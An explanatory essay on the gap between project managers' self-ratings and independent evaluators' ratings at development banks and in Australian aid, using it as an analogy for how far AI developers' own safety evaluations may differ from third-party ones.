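# Self-Reported and Independent Assessments: The Rating Gap in Development Projects and What It Implies for AI Safety Evaluations

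## What is being compared when a self-evaluation and an independent evaluation disagree?

Development banks are government-owned lenders that finance roads, power lines, schools and policy reforms, mostly in poorer countries. When a project ends, the staff who managed it report what it achieved and rate it. The larger banks also have an independent evaluation office that reviews the same project and rates it again. Both use the same criteria and scale, so the two ratings are directly comparable. The banks have accumulated thousands of these pairs, and the managers' ratings tend to be higher.

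Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) models are in much the same position as the project managers. They test their own models, decide what counts as a pass and publish the results, including results that bear on whether a model is safe to release. Outsiders check some of this work, but nobody has thousands of paired ratings for AI. The aid record is therefore one of the few sources of evidence on how far an organisation's account of its own work usually departs from an outsider's, and on what narrows the gap. This is only an analogy, and its first limit is that the "independent" rating usually depends on the self-evaluation far more than the word suggests.

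### A road project and its two ratings

Pakistan's 2010 floods, the worst in its history, affected 20 million people and damaged long stretches of the national highways. A first emergency loan from the Asian Development Bank paid for part of the repairs. In March 2016 the bank's president asked its board for a further $196.9 million, to which Pakistan would add $21.9 million. The proposal, the bank's *Report and Recommendation of the President to the Board of Directors* (2016), contains the targets against which evaluators would later judge the project. The money was to rebuild 212 km of highway and 33 bridges by the end of 2020, and to set up units for managing traffic after disasters. By the end of 2021 traffic was to move at the designated speeds, compared with 20–40 km an hour in 2015. Staff expected an economic return of 20% a year. They also warned that funding for road maintenance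 was inadequate.

The Asian Development Bank's post-flood highways project in Pakistan delivered 201 km of highway and 21 bridges. In its completion report, which is the bank's form of self-evaluation, the project team put the economic return at 17.1% and rated the project successful. Profit's *ADB rates Pakistan post-flood highways project less than successful* (2025) reported that the bank's Independent Evaluation Department published its own rating, "less than successful", in late December 2025. The department had done a validation, in which it checks the self-evaluation and then gives its own rating. According to Business Recorder's *Highways rehabilitation* (2025), the validators agreed that the project was relevant and efficient. They marked it down on effectiveness because they saw too little evidence that traffic had become safer and faster, and because the Pakistani government had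 paid for twelve cancelled bridges itself. They also marked it down on sustainability because the completion report did not clearly show that maintenance budgets would be large enough.

The team and the validators drew different conclusions from the same gaps in the evidence. They disagreed very little about what happened, and nobody disputes the kilometres or the bridges.

### How a validator reaches a rating

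Under the Asian Development Bank's *Guidelines for the Evaluation of Public Sector Operations* (2016), the regional department that ran the project writes the completion report without the evaluation department's involvement. The evaluation department then validates the report, mainly through a desk review that takes two or three weeks. Often an outside expert writes the first draft of the validation in a few days, using the loan proposal, the completion report and the supervision files, and evaluation staff then revise it and settle the ratings. The regional department has two weeks to comment and may attach its disagreement to the published version, but the evaluators decide the final rating.

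The World Bank, the largest of these lenders, has a similar process but requires the validator to request an interview with the project team's last leader, who can supply facts that the completion report left out. At the Asian Development Bank, talking to the project officer is optional. The World Bank's validator must request the interview before finishing a draft and may not show the leader the draft or the proposed ratings, according to the World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *Guidance Manual for Independent Evaluation Group Validators* (2024), presumably to keep the discussion about the project rather than the grade. A senior evaluator then reviews the draft, and the regional director gets ten working days to comment. New and credible information in those comments can change a rating, and the validator must label it as coming from the region, but comments that repeat the completion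 report should not.

The two ratings are mostly based on the same file, and the people being assessed assembled most of it. A validator working from a desk can notice that a claim lacks support, but is much less likely to notice that a traffic count is wrong. If the count is wrong, both ratings rely on the same error, and the difference between them doesn't reveal it. The difference is therefore only a rough guide to inflation, the amount by which a self-reported result is more favourable than the truth.

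A field evaluation can catch some of what a validation misses, because the evaluators gather new evidence. At the Asian Development Bank it takes a specialist about three months of full-time work, with site visits, interviews and sometimes surveys, and its ratings replace those of the validation. The bank completes more than 130 public and private sector projects a year. *Independent Evaluation at Asian Development Bank*, by the bank's evaluation chief, Jimenez (2026), puts the number of full project evaluations at only eight to ten, although the evaluation department now validates every completion report. The World Bank's Independent Evaluation Group also validates every completion report, and its *IEG Annual Report 2025* (2025) records 307 validations in fiscal year 2025. The group says it carries out field evaluations for roughly a fifth of projects. For the Pakistani roads, the validators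 recommended a field evaluation in 2026. Evaluators on site could measure traffic speeds and ask the highway authority what it spends on upkeep.

### From criteria to "successful"

The Asian Development Bank rates each project on four equally weighted criteria. It gives each criterion 3 points for a better result than expected, 2 for the expected result, 1 for a result below expectations and 0 for a poor result or none.

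| Criterion | What the evaluator asks | Validators' mark for the Pakistani roads | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Did the aims fit the country's needs and the bank's strategy, and was the design sound? | Relevant | 2 |
| Effectiveness | Did the project achieve its intended outcomes and outputs? | Less than effective | 1 |
| Efficiency | Were the benefits worth the resources? | Efficient | 2 |
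| Sustainability | Will the results last over the project's economic life? | Less than likely sustainable | 1 |

The average determines the overall rating on a four-point scale: highly successful from 2.5, successful from 1.75, less than successful from 0.75, and unsuccessful below that. A single zero rules out success whatever the average. For statistics, the upper two grades count as success and the lower two as failure. The Pakistani project's six points average 1.5, which counts as a failure.

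Business Recorder reports the team's own ratings for efficiency, which the validators left unchanged, and for the project as a whole. The team rated the project successful, which requires at least seven points. It gave two points for efficiency, so it must have given at least five across the other three criteria, where the validators gave four. If the team gave two points for every criterion, the validators lowered both effectiveness and sustainability by one point. Lowering only one of them would have left an average of exactly 1.75, and the project would still have been rated successful.

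The effectiveness rating was a close call. To be effective, a project should meet about 80% of its targets. This one rebuilt 95% of the planned road length but only 64% of the bridges, for a simple average of 79%. Counting the disaster units, which the highway authority did set up, would lift the average above 80%. Evaluators may also give some outputs more weight than others, so arithmetic alone could not settle the rating, and the missing traffic evidence was probably decisive. When outcome data are lacking, the guidelines let an evaluator rely on outputs, provided that the project met its output targets and nothing else gives cause for doubt. The project was twelve bridges short of its target, so it was hard to argue that it met this condition. The guidelines also permit an evaluator to treat a lack of credible evidence as a sign that the project fell short.

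Efficiency was simpler. The bank's usual threshold is an economic return of 12%, so a fall from 20% to 17.1% cost the project nothing.

The World Bank rates projects on a six-point scale: highly satisfactory, satisfactory, moderately satisfactory, and three matching unsatisfactory grades. The top three count as success. The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group takes the overall grade from a table that combines relevance, efficacy (its word for effectiveness) and efficiency, rather than averaging them. A project rated "modest" for efficacy cannot receive any of the top three grades, however high its other ratings. Validators discuss the risk that results will not last, but they do not rate it.

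Under these rules, similar marks can lead to opposite verdicts. A project that performs as expected on everything except effectiveness, where it falls somewhat short, passes at the Asian Development Bank with seven points but fails at the World Bank. If it falls short only on efficiency and sustainability, it fails at the Asian Development Bank and passes at the World Bank. Success rates from different banks are therefore not directly comparable, and a difference of ten percentage points between managers' and evaluators' ratings can mean different things at the two banks.

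Lowering a project's targets partway through can also distort its rating, since a team could turn a failure into a success by promising less. At the Asian Development Bank, an approved cut in scope does not automatically lower the standard for effectiveness. When a project has lowered its aims, the World Bank's Independent Evaluation Group generally rates it twice, once against the original aims and once against the revised ones, and weights each rating by the share of money spent before and after the change. A skills project in Rwanda was rated 3 on the six-point scale against its original aims and 4 against its revised ones. Only a tenth of the money had been spent before the first revision, so the weighted rating was 3.9, which rounds up to 4 and counts as a success.

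### Counting the disagreements

The Pakistani road project is one disconnect, meaning a single project on which the two ratings differ. To describe a whole portfolio of projects, let N be the number of projects with both ratings. Let S be the number that their own managers rate successful, and V the number that the independent office rates successful. Then:

Rating gap = 100 × (S − V) / N

Disconnect rate = 100 × (projects with two different ratings) / N

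Downgrade rate = 100 × (projects whose rating the office lowers) / N

The rating gap is measured in percentage points. Some banks call the overall difference "variance". The disconnect and downgrade rates depend on the scale used. On the full six-point scale, they include a drop from satisfactory to moderately satisfactory, which the rating gap leaves out because both grades count as success.

Suppose that a bank closes 100 projects. These numbers are invented:

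| | Office: successful | Office: not successful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team: successful | 62 | 18 | 80 |
| Team: not successful | 6 | 14 | 20 |
| Total | 68 | 32 | 100 |

The teams count 80 successes and the office counts 68, so the rating gap is 12 points. The 62 projects that both sides call successful appear in both totals and cancel out. What remains is the 18 projects that the office moved down across the success line, minus the 6 that it moved up. This holds for any portfolio. With D for downgrades across the line and U for upgrades across it:

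Rating gap = 100 × (D − U) / N

The two sides therefore disagreed about success on 24 projects, although the gap is only 12. If the office also lowered 15 ratings and raised 3 without crossing the line, the same 100 projects have a disconnect rate of 42% on the full scale and a downgrade rate of 33%. An office that moved 12 projects down and none up would report the same gap of 12 with half as many disagreements about success. One that moved 15 down and 15 up would report no gap, despite disagreeing with the managers about success on 30 projects.

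The rating gap shows how much more favorably managers rate projects overall than independent evaluators do, but it is little help in judging how far to trust the rating of any one project. The disconnect rate is a better guide for that. A gap calculated from validations of every project, or of a random sample, describes the bank as a whole. A gap from field evaluations is harder to generalize, because the Asian Development Bank chooses projects for them deliberately, mostly to feed into larger studies of a country or theme.

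### The counterparts in AI

For an AI model, the self-evaluation is the system card, in which the developer reports the model's capabilities, tests and safety measures at release. These developer-reported results might include a score on a mathematics test or the share of dangerous requests that get past a safeguard, such as refusal training or a filter meant to stop the model from giving harmful help. A third-party evaluation is a test or review by an organisation other than the developer. Outsiders who read the developer's risk assessment, question the developer's staff and note where the evidence is thin are doing a validator's job, and they run the same risk of inheriting the developer's mistakes. When outsiders get access to the model and run their own tests, the nearest equivalent is a field evaluation.

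The main difference is that no office re-rates every AI release on a common scale. Outsiders examine some models and not others, and they often measure something slightly different from what the developer measured. We therefore have no S, V or N to put into the formula, only separate comparisons, each more like the Pakistani road project than the table of 100. Timing weakens the parallel further. A bank's team reports on a finished project, and the independent evaluator later assesses the same road. A developer publishes a system card when people are just starting to use the model, and may change the model or its safeguards soon afterwards. An outsider who gets a worse result a month later may have found inflation in the developer's result, or may have tested a different system.

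## How large is the gap at development banks?

At the Asian Development Bank (ADB), managers rated a larger share of public-sector projects successful than evaluators did, by 12 to 19 percentage points in every year from 2017 to 2023. Gaps at the Inter-American Development Bank (IDB) have been similar or slightly larger. In 2024 the gap rose above 30 points at both banks.

The ADB figures below come from the *2025 Annual Evaluation Review* (2025), in which the bank's evaluators compare nine years of ratings. The IDB figures come from *IDB Group Project Performance* (2025), the yearly report of that bank's evaluation office. Public-sector projects are mainly loans to governments. Private-sector projects are loans to, or stakes in, companies, banks and investment funds.

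| Bank and type of project | Year | Projects | What counts as success | Managers' success rate | Evaluators' success rate | Rating gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADB, public sector | 2016–2023, average | 594 | Top 2 of 4 grades | 86% | 72% | 14 |
| ADB, public sector | 2024 | 73 | Top 2 of 4 grades | 96% | 64% | 32 |
| ADB, private sector | 2016–2023, average | 166 | Top 2 of 4 grades | 72% | 56% | 16 |
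| ADB, private sector | 2024 | 26 | Top 2 of 4 grades | 77% | 46% | 31 |
| IDB, public sector | 2023 | 75 or more | Top 3 of 6 grades | – | – | 18 |
| IDB, public sector | 2024 | 52 or more | Top 3 of 6 grades | 80% or 82% | 47% | 33 |
| IDB, public sector | 2025 | 76 | Top 3 of 6 grades | 82% | 63% | 19 |
| IDB Invest, private sector | 2018 | – | Top 3 of 6 grades | – | – | 21 |
| IDB Invest, private sector | 2025 | 59 | Top 3 of 6 grades | 69% | 68% | 1 |

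The multi-year figures are simple averages of the yearly percentages. The IDB project counts for 2023 and 2024 are minimums because they leave out policy-based loans, which support a government's reforms rather than a particular investment.

The IDB's figures for 2024 are inconsistent. Its evaluators report that they rated 47% of projects positively and that managers rated 82% positively, which is a difference of 35 points, but they give the difference as 33. Somebody may have copied the managers' share from 2025, when it was also 82%, since a gap of 33 points would imply a share of about 80%. The gap was more than 30 points in either case.

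### Nine years of ratings at ADB

The yearly figures for ADB's public-sector projects show how unusual 2024 was:

| | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managers' success rate (%) | 92 | 84 | 90 | 81 | 82 | 89 | 83 | 88 | 96 |
| Evaluators' success rate (%) | 86 | 72 | 75 | 69 | 66 | 72 | 64 | 74 | 64 |
| Rating gap (points) | 6 | 12 | 15 | 12 | 16 | 17 | 19 | 14 | 32 |

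Between 2023 and 2024, the share of projects that managers rated successful rose by 8 points and the share that evaluators rated successful fell by 10, so both groups seem to have contributed about equally to the jump in the gap. A comparison with 2022 suggests that the managers contributed more. The evaluators rated 64% of projects successful in both 2022 and 2024, while the managers' share rose from 83% to 96%, the highest in the series.

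In 2024, project teams rated 70 of the 73 projects successful. The evaluators rated 47 successful and reported downgrading 23. Since the number rated successful also fell by 23, every downgrade changed a rating from successful to unsuccessful, and no project moved in the other direction.

The IDB figures for 2025 have the same pattern. The managers' 82% and the evaluators' 63% correspond to 62 and 48 of the 76 projects, a difference of 14. The evaluators also count 14 disconnects at the end of the cycle, so all of them must have been downgrades. (The unrounded gap is 18.4 points, a little less than the published 19.)

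All the disagreements were over projects that managers rated successful, which the rating gap alone doesn't show. Managers admitted failure on three projects at ADB in 2024 and on 14 at IDB in 2025, and the evaluators agreed on all 17. When managers claimed success, the evaluators agreed on 47 of 70 projects at ADB (67%) and 48 of 62 at IDB (77%). For someone who has only the managers' rating, these percentages are more useful than the gap because they show how often evaluators confirmed a claim of success. Evaluators confirmed a larger share of these claims in ADB's earlier years, though the 2016–2023 averages imply that the share was at most about 84%.

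ADB's downgrade rate had been rising well before 2024. From 2016 to 2018, the evaluators validated about 50 completion reports a year and downgraded roughly a tenth of them. From 2021 to 2023, they validated more than 100 a year and downgraded about a fifth. In 2024 they downgraded nearly a third. The rating gap averaged 11 points in 2016–2018 and 17 points in 2021–2023. It was close to the downgrade rate in both periods, so the evaluators probably upgraded few projects from unsuccessful to successful.

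If we treat the 73 projects as a sample of ADB's work, the 2024 gap has a margin of error of about 11 points either way. That is precise enough to distinguish 2024 from the earlier average of 14 points, but not to conclude that evaluators will keep downgrading a third of projects. ADB's evaluators warn that the gap fluctuates when samples are small, and they found no statistically significant gap in 2016, 2017 or 2019.

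It is also unclear whether the gap has stayed so wide. The bank's evaluators published ADB's *2026 Annual Evaluation Review* (2026) in April 2026, and ADB (2026) announced it by describing performance in 2025 as "broadly stable". The evaluators normally judge performance from their own ratings. If their success rate stayed near 64%, the gap would be about 20 points if managers' rate returned to 85%, and more than 30 if managers still rated nearly every project successful.

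### A similar gap at IDB, with a different cause

Comparable IDB figures begin in 2021, because in the three years before that managers scored projects from 0 to 1 while evaluators used named grades. The gap of 19 points in 2025 was the second lowest from 2021 to 2025, after 18 points in 2023, so the gaps in 2021 and 2022 must have been at least 19 points. This puts the five-year average at 21 points or more. Most of the difference between that average and ADB's 14 points comes from the choice of years, since ADB's average for 2021–2024 was between 20 and 21 points.

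Both banks recorded a gap of just over 30 points in 2024, but the ratings behind it differed. ADB's managers rated almost every project successful. At IDB, the share of projects that managers rated successful was about the same in 2024 and 2025, while the evaluators' share rose from 47% to 63%. A wide gap alone therefore doesn't show whether managers have become more generous, evaluators have become stricter, or projects have got worse without managers acknowledging it.

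The size of the gap also depends on when it is measured. After the first round of IDB's 2025 validations, in March, the two sides disagreed on 29 of the 76 projects, or 38%. The evaluators then reviewed the disputed cases again and asked managers for missing information, and by May the number of disagreements had fallen to 14. The published gap of 19 points reflects the ratings after those exchanges. A bank whose evaluators published their first ratings would report a wider gap, even if its managers were no more optimistic than IDB's.

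The private-sector figures vary more, so no single year can be taken as typical. IDB Invest, the group's private-sector arm, had a gap of 21 points in 2018 and of one point in 2025, when the difference was a single project out of 59. ADB's private-sector gap rose from 14 points to 31 in 2024. (The text of ADB's review describes an increase "by" 31 points, but the accompanying chart shows an increase to 31.) Managers rated 20 of that year's 26 projects successful and the evaluators 12, a difference of eight projects. The gap was even wider in 2018, at 36 points, but the evaluators did not find it statistically significant. ADB evaluated only 35 private-sector projects from 2016 to 2018, or about a dozen a year, so a difference of four projects is enough to produce a gap of that size. By 2021 the gap was down to 4 points.

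### Which criteria carry the gap

ADB's evaluators attribute the 2024 gap in public-sector projects partly to managers' higher ratings and partly to downgrades for efficiency and sustainability. They lowered efficiency ratings because projects started or ran late and teams had trouble quantifying the economic costs and benefits at completion. They lowered sustainability ratings where they saw too little evidence that the agencies taking over the assets had the money and skills to maintain them. This was one of the two complaints about the Pakistani highways.

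Under ADB's points system, a project that otherwise performed as expected fails if it loses one point on each of these two criteria. If many projects are close to the pass threshold, a modest change in how managers or evaluators rate individual criteria can therefore widen the rating gap.

At IDB, self-ratings and independent ratings differ most on effectiveness and efficiency, and least on relevance and sustainability. Effectiveness makes up 40% of the overall rating for an investment loan, and the other three criteria make up 20% each. Evaluators also rated effectiveness positively least often in 2025, for only 41% of projects, compared with 75% for efficiency, 80% for sustainability and 82% for relevance.

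Efficiency is the only criterion that causes problems at both banks. To support an efficiency rating, a project team usually has to produce an economic analysis that compares benefits with costs or shows that the results came at a reasonable cost. IDB's evaluators rated 15 of 60 investment loans negatively on efficiency, mostly because the analysis used unreliable assumptions or covered less than the required 60% of the project's resources. A reader can spot either flaw without visiting the project. Sustainability drove many of the downgrades at ADB but few at IDB, although both banks ask roughly the same question about whether results will last.

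For ADB's private-sector projects, evaluators disagreed with managers mostly about development results and "additionality", meaning whether the bank contributed something the borrower could not have obtained elsewhere. The evaluators concluded that in many cases the borrower could have raised enough money on suitable terms without ADB. Some projects had also missed their planned results, or the bank had not received the reports it needed to check them.

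### Infrastructure accounts for most of the growth

ADB's managers agree that the gap has widened. In *Management's Response to IED's 2025 Annual Evaluation Review* (2025), they point out that the gap for public-sector projects has grown mainly in infrastructure and stayed largely the same in other sectors. They promise to help project teams present better evidence, and they ask validators to apply their methods more consistently and be more open to requests for a higher rating.

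Neither document gives a gap for each sector, but a rough estimate is possible for 2024. The three projects that teams rated unsuccessful that year were a rooftop solar programme in India, a power transmission project in Armenia and a public finance programme in Laos. Teams must therefore have rated every transport, water and agriculture project successful, so the rating gap in those sectors is the share of projects that evaluators rated unsuccessful.

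Over 2022–2024, the evaluators failed 62% of projects in water and urban development, 41% in transport and 39% in agriculture, which ADB counts as infrastructure. If 2024 was like the three years as a whole, the gap was around 60 points in water projects and around 40 in transport. In education, where teams also rated everything successful in 2024, the evaluators failed only 13% over the three years. These estimates come from small groups of projects, and the real figures for 2024 could be quite different, but the difference between water and education is too large to be an accident of one year.

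In 2022–2024 the evaluators rated only 32% of water projects likely to be sustainable and 49% effective. The share rated efficient fell from 72% in 2019–2021 to 46% in 2022–2024. The evaluators mention uncertain funding for maintenance, no means of recovering costs from users, and local agencies that lacked the capacity to manage the work.

Many of the failed infrastructure projects belonged to multitranche financing facilities, which are large programmes that ADB funds through a series of loans over up to ten years. The evaluators rated 41% of these successful in 2022–2024, down from 64% in 2016–2018. Some never received their later loans, and others ran out of time. Management argues that such long programmes are more exposed to price rises and changes in government priorities, and wants ADB to assess them separately. Leaving them out raises the evaluators' success rate for infrastructure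 from 59% to 67%, still well below the 84% for other sectors.

### Why the banks' figures are hard to compare

The rules for combining criteria have a large effect on the success rate. IDB's evaluators rated 48 projects successful overall in 2025 but only 31 effective, so at least 17 projects passed without achieving enough of their objectives. Under a rule like the World Bank's, which fails any project rated "modest" for efficacy, IDB's evaluators could have passed at most 41% of the projects instead of 63%. The managers' success rate would also have fallen by an unknown amount, so the gap could have been wider or narrower. IDB also weights a project's objectives equally when it rates effectiveness, while other development banks let evaluators treat some as more important.

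The World Bank has the longest list of rated projects, but its public ratings dashboard, with data to December 2025, shows the Independent Evaluation Group's ratings without the managers' own. It therefore provides V but not S in the formula for the rating gap. When the group has done a field evaluation, the field rating replaces the one from the desk review, so some published ratings are based on more thorough evidence than others. ADB's evaluator figures also combine desk and field ratings, so a small part of ADB's gap may reflect facts that came to light only after the self-evaluation.

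Pandemic lending makes ADB's recent gap look slightly smaller. Evaluators validated 22 of the bank's loans to help governments cope with COVID-19 and rated all of them successful, though they did not use the standard guidelines and had little rigorous monitoring data. If managers also rated these loans successful, which seems safe to assume, the loans increased the number of projects without adding any disagreement. Without them, the 2022–2024 gap would have been about 22 points instead of about 20.

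The gap can also overstate how much a bank inflates its own ratings. IDB's evaluators acknowledge that missing data, poor indicators or doubts about whether the project caused a result can lower an effectiveness rating, because the guidelines treat a lack of evidence as a lack of results. Of the 45 projects they rated negatively on effectiveness in 2025, 37 had missed outcome targets. The other eight seem to have received negative ratings because of how their results were reported. Some of those projects may have worked well, and their downgrades would then reflect poor documentation.

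In AI, these figures are most comparable to verdicts, such as a developer's judgement that a model is below a danger threshold or that a safeguard is good enough to release. They do not carry over to test scores, because the rating gap does not show how far the two sides differed on each project. A developer that slightly overstated its test scores might change none of its verdicts or all of them, depending on where the threshold lay.

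The comparison is also limited because the bank figures average over hundreds of project teams, while a handful of companies produce most of the developer-reported results that matter for safety. Those companies' habits may differ as much as those of IDB's two arms, which had gaps of 19 points and one point in 2025 even though they belong to the same group and answer to the same evaluation office.

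## Does independent review itself lower the ratings?

The gap between self-reported and independent ratings at a development bank may differ from the effect of independent review on ratings. Managers who expect a check may rate more cautiously than they otherwise would, or more generously because they expect a cut. A better test is to compare ratings before and after an agency introduces independent review for only some of its assessments. Australia introduced it in 2019 for completed projects but not for those still under way. The share of completed projects rated satisfactory then fell by about 21 percentage points relative to ongoing projects, though something other than the new reviewers may have caused part of that fall.

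### What changed in Australia

Australia's foreign ministry runs the country's aid programme. Each year it appraises every aid project with a budget above AU$3 million (about US$2 million), except emergency relief and core funding for international organisations. Project managers and their supervisors score each project from 1 to 6 on criteria including effectiveness and efficiency. While a project is running, senior managers review the scores and sign them off. Until 2019, the final appraisal of a completed project went through much the same internal check. The ministry then put its central evaluation unit in charge of reviewing final appraisals, and the unit hired outside consultants who could change the scores. The process for appraising ongoing projects did not change.

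Terence Wood and Stephen Howes of the Australian National University saw that this was a natural experiment. For *The impact of independent review on assessments of aid project effectiveness* (2024), they assembled 3,096 appraisals from 2014 to 2022, about one in six of them final. The reform replaced internal review with a more independent kind, so their results compare two kinds of review rather than review with no review. The new arrangement was still less independent than the one at ADB or the World Bank, because the evaluation unit belongs to the ministry.

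### Difference-in-differences

A plain before-and-after comparison would mislead if Australian aid happened to get better or worse in 2019 for other reasons. The method called difference-in-differences deals with this by taking the change in the group that the reform affected and subtracting the change in a group that it did not affect. Wood and Howes start from this equation:

Y = α + γ·Final + λ·After + β·(Final × After) + ε

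Y is a project's score in a given year, averaged over effectiveness and efficiency. "Final" is 1 for a final appraisal and 0 for an ongoing one, and "After" is 1 from 2019 onwards. α is the average score of ongoing projects before the reform, γ is the usual difference between final and ongoing appraisals, λ is any change common to both, and ε is what the equation leaves unexplained. β is the extra change in final appraisals once the consultants were reviewing them.

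The estimates are −0.03 for γ, 0.10 for λ and −0.42 for β, which give these averages:

| | Before 2019 | 2019 onwards | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ongoing projects | α | α + 0.10 | +0.10 |
| Completed projects | α − 0.03 | α − 0.35 | −0.32 |
| Difference | −0.03 | −0.45 | −0.42 |

Scores for completed projects fell by about a third of a point, while scores for ongoing projects rose slightly. The 0.42 estimate has a margin of error of about 0.14 either way. Controlling for a project's size, planned length, sector and location in the Pacific barely changes the result. When Wood and Howes compare each project's final score with its own earlier scores, which removes any fixed differences between projects, the fall is 0.45.

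Aid staff use little of the scale from 1 to 6. The middle half of all scores spans a single point, so a fall of 0.45 is 45% of that range. The average score is 4.27, and many projects score just above the 4 they need to count as satisfactory, so a modest drop moves a lot of them below it. When Wood and Howes reduced the effectiveness score to satisfactory or not, the share of projects rated satisfactory fell by 21 percentage points, with a margin of about 8 either way. That is close to ADB's recent rating gap for public-sector projects, although the scales and criteria differ.

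### Year by year

The effect varied. The table shows how far the share of completed projects with satisfactory effectiveness fell relative to ongoing projects, with 2018 as the base year.

| Year | All projects (points) | Against each project's own earlier ratings (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | −20 | −21 |
| 2020 | −23 | −8 |
| 2021 | −34 | −27 |
| 2022 | −30 | −21 |

Each figure has a margin of error of roughly 14 to 18 points, so the table is better evidence that ratings fell than of how they changed along the way. It also slightly exaggerates the fall, because completed projects did unusually well in 2018. The falls in the first column would be about 6 points smaller if measured against the 2014–2018 average.

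The researchers' earlier report with colleagues, *Recent trends in Australian aid performance* (Howes et al., 2023), shows the same pattern in simpler form. The gap between the shares of ongoing and completed projects rated satisfactory was only 3 percentage points in 2014–2018, but it averaged 24 points in 2019–2022 and 30 in the last two of those years.

### Could something else explain the fall?

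The method assumes that without the reform, scores for completed and ongoing projects would have moved in parallel. Nobody can observe that directly, but Wood and Howes checked whether they did so from 2014 to 2018. Scores for completed projects rose relative to the others by 0.03 a year, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If that drift was real and had continued, it would have raised completed projects' scores relative to ongoing ones, so it can't explain a fall.

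Managers also don't appear to have rushed to close weak projects before the consultants arrived, even though the ministry had announced the change in advance. Early closures were a small share of completions in every year and did not surge in 2018 or 2019. Such a rush would have removed some failures from the later group and hidden part of the effect.

The larger fall in 2021 is harder to interpret, because two other things happened at about the same time. One was that the ministry reworded its forms. The question in the final appraisal had been whether a project achieved its expected "outputs and outcomes". From 2021 it covered only outcomes, while the form for ongoing projects still mentioned both. Wood and Howes consider this a possible but unlikely cause, because the layout of both forms changed a great deal that year without affecting the scores of ongoing projects. But the wording may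 matter more than they allow. A project that built everything it promised but could not show the benefits would have found it easier to meet the old standard, and the highway project in Pakistan failed for much that reason.

The other event was the pandemic. According to ministry staff, 2021 was the first year in which COVID-19 could have affected the appraisals. Scores for ongoing projects did not fall that year, and Wood and Howes infer that the pandemic did hurt Australian aid but that the harm showed up only in the externally reviewed appraisals. This is plausible, and the ministry blamed COVID-19 for lower effectiveness that year. But a project in its last months, unlike one with three years left, cannot postpone its work until the borders reopen. If the pandemic did more damage to projects that were about to close, part of the 2021 fall in scores reflected a true difference in performance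 rather than an effect of external review.

Neither the new wording nor the pandemic can explain the fall in 2019 and 2020. The average for those two years is about 16 points below the whole earlier period for all projects, or about 10 points below when each project is compared with its own earlier ratings. These figures are rough, but they are a safer guide to the effect of the reform alone than the headline figure of 21 points.

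### Papua New Guinea

Papua New Guinea receives more Australian aid than any other country, and its weak public administration and persistent violence make it a hard place to run a project. Yet under internal review its projects had the second-highest average score in the Pacific, which surprised the researchers who first reported it. Among all countries where Australia had projects large enough to appraise, it ranked just below the middle. In the externally reviewed appraisals it ranked fourth from the bottom.

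External review lowered scores by nearly 0.4 points in other countries and by about 0.35 points more than that in Papua New Guinea. The difference has a margin of error of about 0.3, so its size is very uncertain. If the difference is real, the old Australian scores were inflated unevenly, and subtracting the same amount from each would not have corrected them. It would also undermine a common defence of self-evaluations, which is that inflated scores still rank projects correctly as long as the inflation is even.

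### Why the consultants marked projects down

A lower score is not necessarily more accurate. Wood and Howes give several reasons for trusting the consultants. The consultants had full information on each project's performance and could ask for more, and they discussed their revisions with the project teams, who could contest them. The results for Papua New Guinea also fit what people familiar with the country would expect. These are reasons to think the reviews were careful, but they are not a check against the projects' actual results.

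The consultants' lower scores are odd, because the ministry was paying them and a firm that wants its contract renewed has little to gain from making its client look bad. Michaelowa and Borrmann, who modelled the incentives in aid evaluation, treat collusion between evaluator and project manager as one of the central problems. Wood and Howes thought the reform might well change nothing.

They offer some possible explanations but could not test any of them. The consultants belonged to professional circles that value honest evaluation and effective aid. They also dealt with the central evaluation unit, which had less reason to pressure them than the country teams whose projects they were rating did. Finally, in May 2020 the ministry demoted average project performance to a minor indicator with no target, which may have made lower scores easier to tolerate, though this came too late to explain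 the fall in 2019.

The low ratings did little political damage. In 2021 and 2022 the ministry reported unsatisfactory ratings for 36 projects worth about a billion dollars. Devpolicy Blog's *Two in five Australian aid investments rated unsatisfactory* (2023) called this "a great vulnerability" if nobody explained it, but Wood and Howes found only one newspaper article on the subject. Consultants might be less frank where a bad rating could force out a minister or make a product fail.

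### Weaker evidence from the development banks

Other researchers have compared projects that received different kinds of review. These comparisons are weaker evidence, because the projects may also have differed in other ways.

Bulman, Kolkma and Kraay (2015), in *Good Countries or Good Projects*, analysed 1,342 ADB projects, a third of which had been rated only by their own managers. After controlling for year, sector and several country and project features, they found that projects validated by desk review were about 20 points less likely to count as successful than those with only a self-evaluation. For projects with a field evaluation, the difference was 10 to 13 points. It would be surprising if desk reviews were harsher than site visits, and the margins of error are wide enough that the difference may not be real. ADB also did most of its field evaluations before 2007 and all of its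 validations afterwards, so the two figures largely describe different periods. Wood and Howes report that Feeny and Vuong (2017), in *Explaining Aid Project and Program Success*, also found lower scores under stricter review, using ADB data from 1970 to 2010.

At the World Bank, Bulman and colleagues found no significant difference in ratings between projects with a desk review and projects with a field evaluation. This doesn't contradict the ADB result, because the World Bank's independent office had reviewed every project in their sample. They were comparing two kinds of independent rating.

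Kilby and Michaelowa (2016), in *What influences World Bank project evaluations?*, followed the same projects from one rating to the next. Among nearly 1,400 that went on to a field evaluation, evaluators changed similar shares of the satisfactory and unsatisfactory ratings, 14.6% and 15.4%. Because far more projects had started out as satisfactory, downgrades outnumbered upgrades by 157 to 45, and the share rated satisfactory fell by 8 percentage points. That drop is therefore not clear evidence that closer review lowers ratings.

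Two very different explanations fit those numbers. If the field evaluators were always right, the first raters had passed nearly 40% of the projects that deserved to fail and failed only about 5% of those that deserved to pass, which is serious inflation. If the first ratings were all correct and the evaluators changed about 15% of them at random, the table would look the same. Noise in the second rating can therefore produce a gap whenever most of the first ratings are favourable. The Australian study is less exposed to this problem because it used a six-point scale, and its averages left reviewers room to move most scores up or down.

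From the mid-1990s the bank's independent office checked ratings at a desk before entering them in its database, so many of the "first" ratings were not purely the managers' own. When choosing projects for field evaluation, the office favoured those with a satisfactory rating and those with a poorly written completion report. Projects in countries popular with tourists were also more likely to get a visit, even after the researchers controlled for population.

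Kilby and Michaelowa also found signs of political influence in the evaluators' own ratings. When a borrowing country held a temporary seat on the United Nations (UN) Security Council, its projects were 6 to 10 points more likely to get a satisfactory rating from a field evaluation than other projects with the same first rating. The effect was strongest for large borrowers. The result is only suggestive because it excludes the 2002 fiscal year, when projects in such countries did worse. Still, an office that is independent of project managers can face other pressures.

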